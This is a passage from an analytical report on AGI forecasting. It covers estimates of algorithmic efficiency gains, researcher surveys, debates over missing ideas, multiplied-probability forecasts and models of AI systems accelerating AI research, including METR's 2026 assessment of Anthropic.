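If the 12-fold and 3.7-fold savings in compute multiplied, the combined saving would be 44-fold. But the newest model trained on the newest data improved on the 2019 combination by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the contributions as mostly independent because adding them together explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at one compute budget, but independent effects on scores do not guarantee that savings in compute will multiply.

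Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. One newer dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Selecting too strictly can hurt these models, because the developer runs out of good text and has to repeat it.

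The experiment also underrates much of the work on model design. Many innovations made large training runs possible by preventing training from breaking down or by reducing the memory needed. Such an innovation appears to save no compute in a small run that would have worked without it, even though a large run may require it. Measuring only compute savings therefore gives some essential innovations no credit for past progress.

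Data can also pass on the benefits of compute used for earlier models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The review for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, while using only 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute needed to train BERT. Likewise, when new models learn from text that older models wrote, part of the gain credited to better data comes from compute used on the older models.

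Gains from better data may not continue at the same rate. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help. Their experiment did not include AI-generated text or new material that companies buy from experts, so it does not show how far those can replace the web. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms in the narrower sense are contributing more than they did from 2022 to 2024. Examples include reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trying tasks and getting feedback, and new model designs from companies such as DeepSeek.

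### How fast efficiency improves each year

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates for pretraining, which imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, or efficiency gains of about 2.8-, 4- and 3-fold a year. The first is the statistical estimate from Ho and colleagues, the second is a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Because these are estimates of different quantities, their close agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

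The experiments give lower figures. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues grows 2.1-fold a year up to 2023, but it leaves out gains from better data. Patel and Han found 1.57-fold growth a year from 2019 to 2025, using runs too small to benefit much from innovations that help more at larger scale.

At the other extreme, Ho's best guess in the review for Epoch AI is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Part of the difference is that this figure includes the later stages of training. Measures based on predicting text miss those stages, as METR (2025) notes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Developers publish too little about their later training stages for anyone to measure the trend well.

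Estimates also differ because some measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, and the result depends on the level chosen. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 4.1 each year, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another early model, fell by a factor of only about 1.7. With few models to compare, the method can produce absurd results, including one estimate of a 30,000-fold reduction per year.

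Developers who are catching up can also train on the outputs of stronger models, which developers at the frontier cannot do. Catch-up rates may therefore overstate the benefit of better methods for the largest training runs, which are the most likely to produce AGI first. But Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress.

The estimated rate of efficiency gains strongly affects the forecast. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency gains of 2.1-fold a year account for 35% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and tenfold gains account for 62%. If AGI requires a million times more effective compute, it would take about 6.5 years to reach at the lower rate and 3.7 years at the higher one. The lower rate is better for forecasts that count only improvements in pretraining methods. If they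 also include data and later training, a higher rate is more suitable, probably several-fold a year, with wide error bars.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys provide a rough check on these calculations. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine learning researchers how much less progress AI would have made if one input had been scarcer. The whole survey received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%, and each person answered only some of the questions.

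| Imagined change over the past decade (or n years for hardware) | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort, such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000 | 25% |
| Computing costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort to enlarge and improve training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

These are but-for effects, so they can add up to 220%. The questions also assume reductions of different sizes. Halving the number of researchers still leaves 500 working every year, whereas the hardware question roughly halves the improvement in hardware on a logarithmic scale. The answers therefore don't show that hardware matters more than twice as much as researchers.

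The answers for hardware and algorithms are larger than the statistical estimates suggest. If physical compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms supplied 42%, halving the logarithmic growth of physical compute would remove 29% of the total, and halving that of algorithms would remove 21%. The researchers' median answers were 60% for hardware and 50% for algorithms, even though the hardware question covered only the price of computing, not spending on it. They may have been allowing for interactions, such as cheap hardware attracting researchers and making more experiments possible.

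Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and many more people than expected answered exactly 0% or exactly 100%. Respondents again thought that slower falls in computing costs would have reduced progress the most. Algorithmic progress had tied with training data for second place in 2022, but this time respondents put it, along with researcher effort, among the inputs whose halving mattered least. Grace and colleagues still concluded that all five inputs had contributed substantially, and that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the idea that cheap computing was the dominant cause.

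## Whether AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a single idea, the Transformer, accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023. A forecaster in 2015 could have extrapolated chip prices but could not have predicted the Transformer. If AGI depends on another idea of that size, its date depends partly on when someone has that idea, which forecasters can't predict from trends in computing power. The people who build the leading systems disagree about whether AGI needs such an idea, and several have changed their minds since 2024.

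### What leading researchers think is missing

The most confident view is that developers already have the methods and mainly need to scale them up. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote in July 2026 that people have found a way to turn energy into compute, "and compute into intelligence". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Both were commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development.

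These comments are some evidence because the people who made them probably see models before the public does. But they are a few sentences long and give no argument, and someone can think AGI is close and still expect to need a new idea or two. The past record is better evidence, since GPT models kept improving with scale well past the point where Yudkowsky suspected they would stop.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks current systems lack several abilities but expects AGI very soon. In October 2026 he said it was two to three years away, after saying three to five earlier in the year, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* adds that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, in which a system is given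 only the physics known before Einstein's discoveries to see whether it can make them itself.

新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a reposted Chinese article and so a weaker source, reports Hassabis's views from June on what AI still lacks. In his view, a model that can take in very long texts still has no lasting memory. It also needs to consolidate what it learns without forgetting what it knew, and to start posing questions as well as answering them. In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. By October he saw difficult problems ahead, but none that looked impossible.

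Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, was closely associated with scaling but has moved further away from it. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that an "age of scaling" had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. He did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years (2030 to 2045).

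Sutskever's main reason is that today's models generalise far worse than people do. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins contests. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career.

Evolution might explain why people learn some skills so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but relies on eyes and reflexes that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever argues that evolution cannot have prepared anybody for mathematics or programming, yet people learn those efficiently too. He infers that the brain uses some better general method of learning, and that engineers can therefore find one. He acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could complicate this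 inference.

This argument is strong evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but weaker evidence that AGI needs one. Patel suggested in the interview that developers could instead train models on a much wider range of tasks. A model that had practised every kind of cognitive work, at enormous expense, would count as AGI under the definition used here, even if it learned much worse than a person. Poor generalisation rules out this approach only if important work keeps changing, or if developers cannot turn that work into practice tasks.

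Sutskever distinguishes between ideas that are necessary and ideas that save effort. One example of the second kind is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going partway through, so that a model can learn before it finishes. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them. More compute can replace an idea like that, but he does not think it can replace whatever makes people generalise reliably.

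Sutskever soon softened the claim about petering out, clarifying that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 he believed his company, Safe Superintelligence, had research "worthy of scaling up", and that Nvidia had agreed to supply about ten times more compute. The company had released no notable models or papers by then. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge whether he has found the missing idea.

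Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have gone furthest in rejecting the present approach. LeCun argues that text contains too little about how the world works, and that AI should learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this idea. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit growing compute are always the most effective in the end. But Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models are a dead end because they imitate what people write and do not learn from the results of their own actions.

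François Chollet used to hold a similar view. He designed the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and for years language models did very badly on them. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, and in 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to five.

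People can believe that ideas are missing and still expect AGI soon. Hassabis lists several gaps and expects AGI by 2029. The low end of Sutskever's range was five years away.

### Counting the ideas already found

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a forecasting model based on a list of past insights in AI. The model fits a distribution to estimate what fraction of the insights needed for AGI have already been found. The rate at which past insights arrived then suggests how long the rest will take.

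A simplified version shows what drives the answer. Suppose a forecaster lists n insights so far and expects k more in the next ten years. If the total that AGI requires follows a Pareto distribution, which suits quantities that might span many factors of ten, then:

chance that k more insights are enough = 1 − (n / (n + k))^α

The number α expresses the forecaster's optimism. If α is 1, the fraction already found is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If α is 0.5, the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that people have found less than a quarter. With a list of 70 insights since 1956, the chances of AGI within ten years are:

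| | 10 more insights | 20 more insights |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 12.5% | 22% |
| α = 0.5 | 6.5% | 12% |

The 12.5% matches what Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives for seventy years without AGI, because counting insights is the same as counting years if one insight arrives each year. The list adds information only if ideas are now arriving faster or slower than their average since 1956, and this is hard to measure. People remember many small recent ideas and have forgotten the small ones of the 1970s, which makes the current rate look too high. On the other hand, nobody yet knows which of last year's papers will matter.

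Counting ideas also gives each one equal weight. If a few innovations produce most of the gains, a list of fifty insights could contain only two that mattered much. The list also can't be used to determine α, because it doesn't show how many ideas remain to be found.

A short list of specific gaps is easier to reason about. Suppose AGI needs three more ideas, and each takes an average of three years to find once researchers start looking, with the same chance of success at every moment. If different teams look for all three at once, they will find the last one after 5.5 years on average, and the chance of having all three within three years is 25%. If researchers can't start looking for each idea until they have found the one before, the average wait is nine years and the chance of having all three within three years is 8%. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is therefore easier to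 accept if teams can work on memory, consolidation and posing questions in parallel, or if that work is already well advanced.

### Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took the opposite approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), listing what has to happen first and multiplying the probabilities. The product shrinks quickly as steps are added, which makes the method both attractive and dangerous. Ten steps that each have a 60% chance give 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

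Their milestone was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the steps before it had succeeded:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
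| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The forecast depends mostly on hardware and the economy, and missing ideas in the usual sense play a small part. On a logarithmic scale, the first step accounts for 9% of the drop from certainty to 0.4%, while running costs account for 33%.

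Critics attacked the method as well as the numbers, and first questioned whether the steps are independent. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, AI is fairly easy and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. In the other, it is hard and each step has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, but the probability that all ten succeed is 17%, nearly thirty times the 0.6% it would be if the steps were independent. Early successes are evidence that AI is fairly easy, so they should raise the estimates for the later steps.

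Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already done this, since each of their figures assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Without that assumption, their probabilities would have been much lower. The reply is formally correct, but such estimates are hard to make. To estimate the fifth row, they had to imagine a world in which researchers have already invented AGI algorithms that learn quickly, run cheaply and control good robots. They gave companies only a 46% chance of building enough chips and power stations in that world, though a critic pointed out that such systems could help to design and build both.

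The steps depend on one another, as an exchange about learning speed shows. A critic noted that people learn most physical skills within ten years and can do research after about twenty. An AI that learned no more efficiently but ran ten times as fast would need two years, and developers can train thousands of copies in parallel. The reply was that practice in the real world would be the bottleneck. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and score the result, whereas self-driving car companies had to send out fleets of real cars and pay people to supervise them. But the reply included the concession that learning speed would be an obstacle only if the algorithms arrived late, around 2038 for example. The 40% therefore depends on when the first step succeeds, which a yes-or-no estimate for that step leaves out.

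The method also depends on all ten steps being necessary. A strong result in one area can make up for a weak one in another. For example, much better algorithms reduce the need for cheap hardware. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the correct answer is one half.

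Some of the steps are also irrelevant to AGI as defined here, because robots, a cost below $25 an hour and a vast expansion of chip production all concern wide use. Without those three rows, the same figures give 9% instead of 0.4%. (This is only a rough correction, because a system too expensive to run at all would not count either, and the later probabilities assumed the earlier steps.)

The result depends on whether the list is complete, since adding a missing obstacle would lower it and adding a missing alternative route would raise it. If ten steps each had a 60% chance of success, multiplying those chances would give 0.6%. If each step also had a substitute that worked 30% of the time when the main route failed, the product would rise to 3.7%. Long lists tend to leave out substitutes because obstacles are easier to name in advance than ways around them.

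The figure under 1% is therefore poor evidence against AGI by 2043, but the estimates behind it show where the forecasters expect trouble. They called a forecast above 60% for the algorithms completely reasonable, but found it hard to justify anything near 100%. They were closer to their critics on the question of missing ideas than their final figure suggests.

### Reasoning models as a test case

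Reasoning models arrived after 2023, and the best ECI score has risen more than twice as fast since their arrival as it did before. They are a recent case for studying how much difference one advance makes and whether anyone could have predicted it.

Epoch AI's trend lines give a rough estimate of how much longer AI progress would have taken without reasoning models. The trend for models without reasoning reaches a score of 135.6 in February 2025, where its data end. At the same rate, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, when the trend for reasoning models had reached 162. It would not have reached 162 until about April 2029, nearly three years later.

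Three years is probably too long. Without reasoning models, developers would have spent the same money and effort on something else, and some of that would have worked. The break from the old trend also wasn't obvious at first. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, which was still inside the 90% range that the old trend implied. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 three months later, clearly above that range.

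More than one idea contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within a few months of one another: models began writing out intermediate steps, developers used much more reinforcement learning, and models spent more compute on each answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the public release of the first reasoning model. That date is uncertain, but it is a reason to doubt that one product caused the whole change.

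There is a good case that reasoning models were foreseeable. Researchers knew by 2022 that language models did better when they wrote out their steps. DeepMind's game-playing systems had combined learning with search since 2016. In 2021 Andy Jones found that a system playing the board game Hex could match a tenfold increase in training compute by using about fifteen times more compute while it played. A forecaster who knew all this could have predicted that developers would try substituting compute at answer time for training compute in language models. Sutskever told Patel that o1 did not take an exceptional amount of compute to develop.

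Chollet's results support the view that AGI needs new ideas. He argued that neither giving GPT-4 more compute nor training larger versions of the 2019–2023 models would have been enough to reach o3's score. Someone had to work out a training procedure that made long chains of reasoning reliable, and many attempts before 2024 had disappointing results.

The advance is best described as foreseeable in direction, but not in its date or the size of the gain. A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency measured over ten years already includes several such surprises, so a forecaster who extrapolates it implicitly predicts more of them. Adding a separate delay for "one more breakthrough" may therefore count the same difficulty twice, unless AGI needs a different kind of idea from those behind past gains.

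The faster trend might not last. Developers began with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. They cannot do that once it takes up most of their training compute. Based on what people were saying online, Sutskever thought in November 2025 that some developers already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The speed-up also did not extend to every benchmark. Epoch AI found none on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

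### How soon somebody else would have had the idea

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, makes the classic case that individual discoverers are replaceable. It lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary components, somebody will put them together.

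In predicting when an idea will be discovered, the gap between independent discoverers matters more than how many there are. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day in 1876. But Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz, and Darwin arrived at natural selection about twenty years before Wallace wrote to him. A list of "simultaneous" discoveries can therefore include gaps longer than most current forecasts of the time until AGI.

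Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in the 1960s. He argued that duplicate discoveries are the normal pattern, and that other people would have made most discoveries credited to one person if that person had not published first. Researchers who read that somebody has solved their problem usually drop it, so they don't appear in lists of duplicate discoveries. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that were made more than once, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

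The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce figures close to Merton's. In his model, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples on a tree. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. But only one person reaches for each of another 368 apples, and nobody reaches for a further 368. If discovery works like this, more than half of the discoveries people make have a single discoverer, and many that they could make are left for later. The model fits less well for discoveries with five or more discoverers. It predicts about 4 of these and Merton found 17, so some ideas seem to be much riper for discovery than others.

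Recent AI ideas took little compute to test, which suggests that other people could have found them. Sutskever points out that AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Hundreds of groups could have run either. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at increasing scales, so a lab with fifty promising ideas and little compute may not recognise the right one. Several people are more likely to have the same idea when early experiments need little compute, but someone with a lot of compute still has to confirm that it works.

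Rival companies have also copied each other quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, and R1 scores higher on the ECI (139.7 against 135.8). This shows how fast a company can follow once it knows that something works. It is much weaker evidence of how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had never tried, because, as Sutskever notes, knowing that something different is possible is itself useful.

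A lab is easier to replace when more labs are looking for the same idea. Suppose five labs search independently and each would take ten years on average. The first success then comes after two years on average. With four labs it comes after two and a half, so losing one lab delays it by six months. If only one lab is looking, losing it could delay the idea by a decade or more. Sutskever thinks the age of scaling pushed everybody into doing the same work, until there were more companies than ideas. If he is right, there are fewer independent searches than rival companies. Secrecy also makes labs harder to replace, because others have to rediscover whatever a lab doesn't share. Sutskever, for example, would not describe his ideas about generalisation to Patel.

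### Whether circumstances decide which ideas succeed

Even an idea that many people have had may go nowhere for decades. One cause, described in Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), is that an approach can win because it suits the computers and software of its time, whether or not it is the best one available. Researchers invented and reinvented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s, but deep networks had little success until researchers began to run them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, a well-known experiment in recognising cats used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

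The repeated invention of backpropagation supports Ogburn and Thomas, since no single inventor was needed. But when it became useful depended on the market for games. If gamers had wanted something else, deep learning might have come years later, or a different method might have taken the lead. Today's chips are designed for Transformers, which makes Transformers cheaper to run and makes unfamiliar designs look worse than they are. If AGI needs a very different kind of network, this specialisation could delay AGI even after somebody has had the right idea.

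Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue for a much stronger form of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so the conclusion suits their business. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than a ship with a captain. Their evidence includes simultaneous inventions and the history of the Americas, where people cut off from Eurasia independently developed farming, cities and writing. They think economic incentives will likewise bring about full automation, whatever people prefer.

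The evidence from isolated societies supports the essay's claim about where technology leads much better than it supports any claim about when it gets there. People began farming in different regions thousands of years apart. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico had the idea of the wheel and put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there built carts, probably because there were no animals to pull them. A forecaster could accept everything the essay says about where technology leads and still defend a date of 2030 or 2080 for AGI.

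The essay's conclusion implies that people can change when automation arrives, because it says the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about. Companies and governments can also decide how many teams search for a missing idea, how much compute those teams get and whether they publish what they find.

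## AI systems speeding up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research at AI companies, so the companies can expand their search for new ideas without hiring more people. Better algorithms make these systems better at research, which helps them find the next algorithms sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If the feedback is weak, research speeds up for a while and then slows again as new ideas become harder to find.

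### The research equation

Davidson's calculation with total research used a model in which progress depends on past ideas and on the number of researchers. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which adds a third input:

growth of A per year = δ × A^φ × L^a × C^(1−a)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour (by people and AI systems), C is the compute available for experiments, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect new ones, and a measures how much labour matters relative to experiments. The product L^a × C^(1−a) is the total research input.

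When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. The parameter r measures how steeply the returns diminish:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If research inputs grow 10% a year and efficiency grows 15%, r is 1.5. When both rates are steady, r equals 1/(1 − φ).

While people do the research, r only determines how much progress a company gets for its spending. It becomes far more important once AI systems do all of the work, because a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose for now that experiments are no constraint, so that doubling efficiency doubles the research input. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the results are:

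| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 years | 365 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |

The additional researchers more than make up for the additional difficulty only when r is above 1. When r is below 1, progress peters out unless the company buys more chips. The pattern in the bottom row cannot continue forever, because it would mean infinitely many doublings in less than 20 months, so r has to fall at some point.

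The value of r also changes how much the date of AGI depends on the requirement for it. With r at 1.5, a requirement a thousand times higher delays AGI by less than two months, and the first three doublings take more than half the time needed for ten. The date then depends mainly on how fast research is progressing when the explosion starts. With r at 0.7, the same increase in the requirement adds centuries, and only more hardware could shorten the wait.

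### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has observed a company whose AI systems do all of its research, so forecasters have to estimate r from years when people did most of it. This is difficult because estimates of algorithmic progress are disputed. Suppose research inputs doubled every year. Efficiency growth of 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small training runs, would mean an r of 0.65. Threefold growth would mean 1.6, and tenfold growth 3.3. Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on which estimate is used.

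Past figures may also be too high for this purpose, because companies enlarged their training runs while improving their algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. A company with a fixed number of chips would not get that additional benefit.

Davidson (2026) works through the problem with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this one.

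To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 budget. If matching that model with 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. The logarithm of this gain is 24% smaller than that of the first figure, so an r of 1.5 falls to 1.14 and an r of 1.2 to 0.91.

Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training compute that grows fourfold a year grows only about 1.4-fold in three months, so a new algorithm has little time to benefit from larger runs. Comparisons across many years, such as those between Transformers and older designs, are much more biased.

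This defence depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress. Even if that guess is right, some algorithms may only work at scales nobody has reached, and a company that cannot enlarge its training runs might never discover them.

### Whether experiments hold AI researchers back

The figures in the table above apply only if experiments don't limit progress. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling efficiency doubles only the labour, and the research input rises by a factor of 2^a. An explosion then requires a × r, rather than r alone, to exceed 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a is 0.55. With that value, r has to exceed 1.8, and progress at the company with an r of 1.5 would slow down. The threshold comes back down if better algorithms make the AI systems doing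 the research more skilled as well as more numerous, or if they reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Even this formula may overstate how much extra labour helps, because it assumes that enough labour can always compensate for scarce compute. A stricter view is that the slower-growing input determines the rate of progress. On that view, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would mostly be waiting to use them. Davidson attributes this kind of view to some economists, and thinks the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against it, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute.

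Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. The same evidence does little to test this view, because a bottleneck that appears only at a fivefold speed-up would not be visible at a twofold one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They also interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were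 nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

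The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at their old pace. Adding the internal models makes this hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a larger model raises scores once, while a steeper slope keeps raising them.

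METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is a share of the speedup, not of the research itself. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast, and everything else made it about 1.15 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

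Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. METR's judgement deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but readers still have to take the central conclusion about causes on trust.

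In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why, if METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose growth in training compute normally supplies 40% of progress and better algorithms supply 60%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold.

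Cotra gives a range of four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could supply alone. This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is more valuable than ten times as many colleagues.

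That calculation assumes compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli questions this, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli counts the additional experimental compute separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. For example, if labour and experimental compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect in Greenblatt's model. AI's share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

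Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought the additional compute only because AI had made it useful, AI's total effect includes the progress from that compute as well as AI's direct contribution. But a forecaster who wants to know what would happen with a fixed number of chips has to leave out the additional compute.

### Whether AI can invent methods as well as test them

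METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Researchers could test this directly by asking models to develop a training method as good as one that people had recently developed but the models had not seen. A test of one method could not show how often AI would find other useful ideas that people have missed.

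METR's finding is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. A researcher who chooses a promising idea and leaves the programming, experiments and analysis to AI can work several times as fast, even if the AI rarely has good ideas. But if people still spend a tenth of their former working time choosing ideas, they can work at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. A larger speed-up would require AI systems to learn to choose research directions themselves.

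### Competing explanations for the 2026 speed-up

Anthropic's benchmark scores suggest that progress has accelerated, but the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is much sharper, at about sevenfold since February 2026. METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

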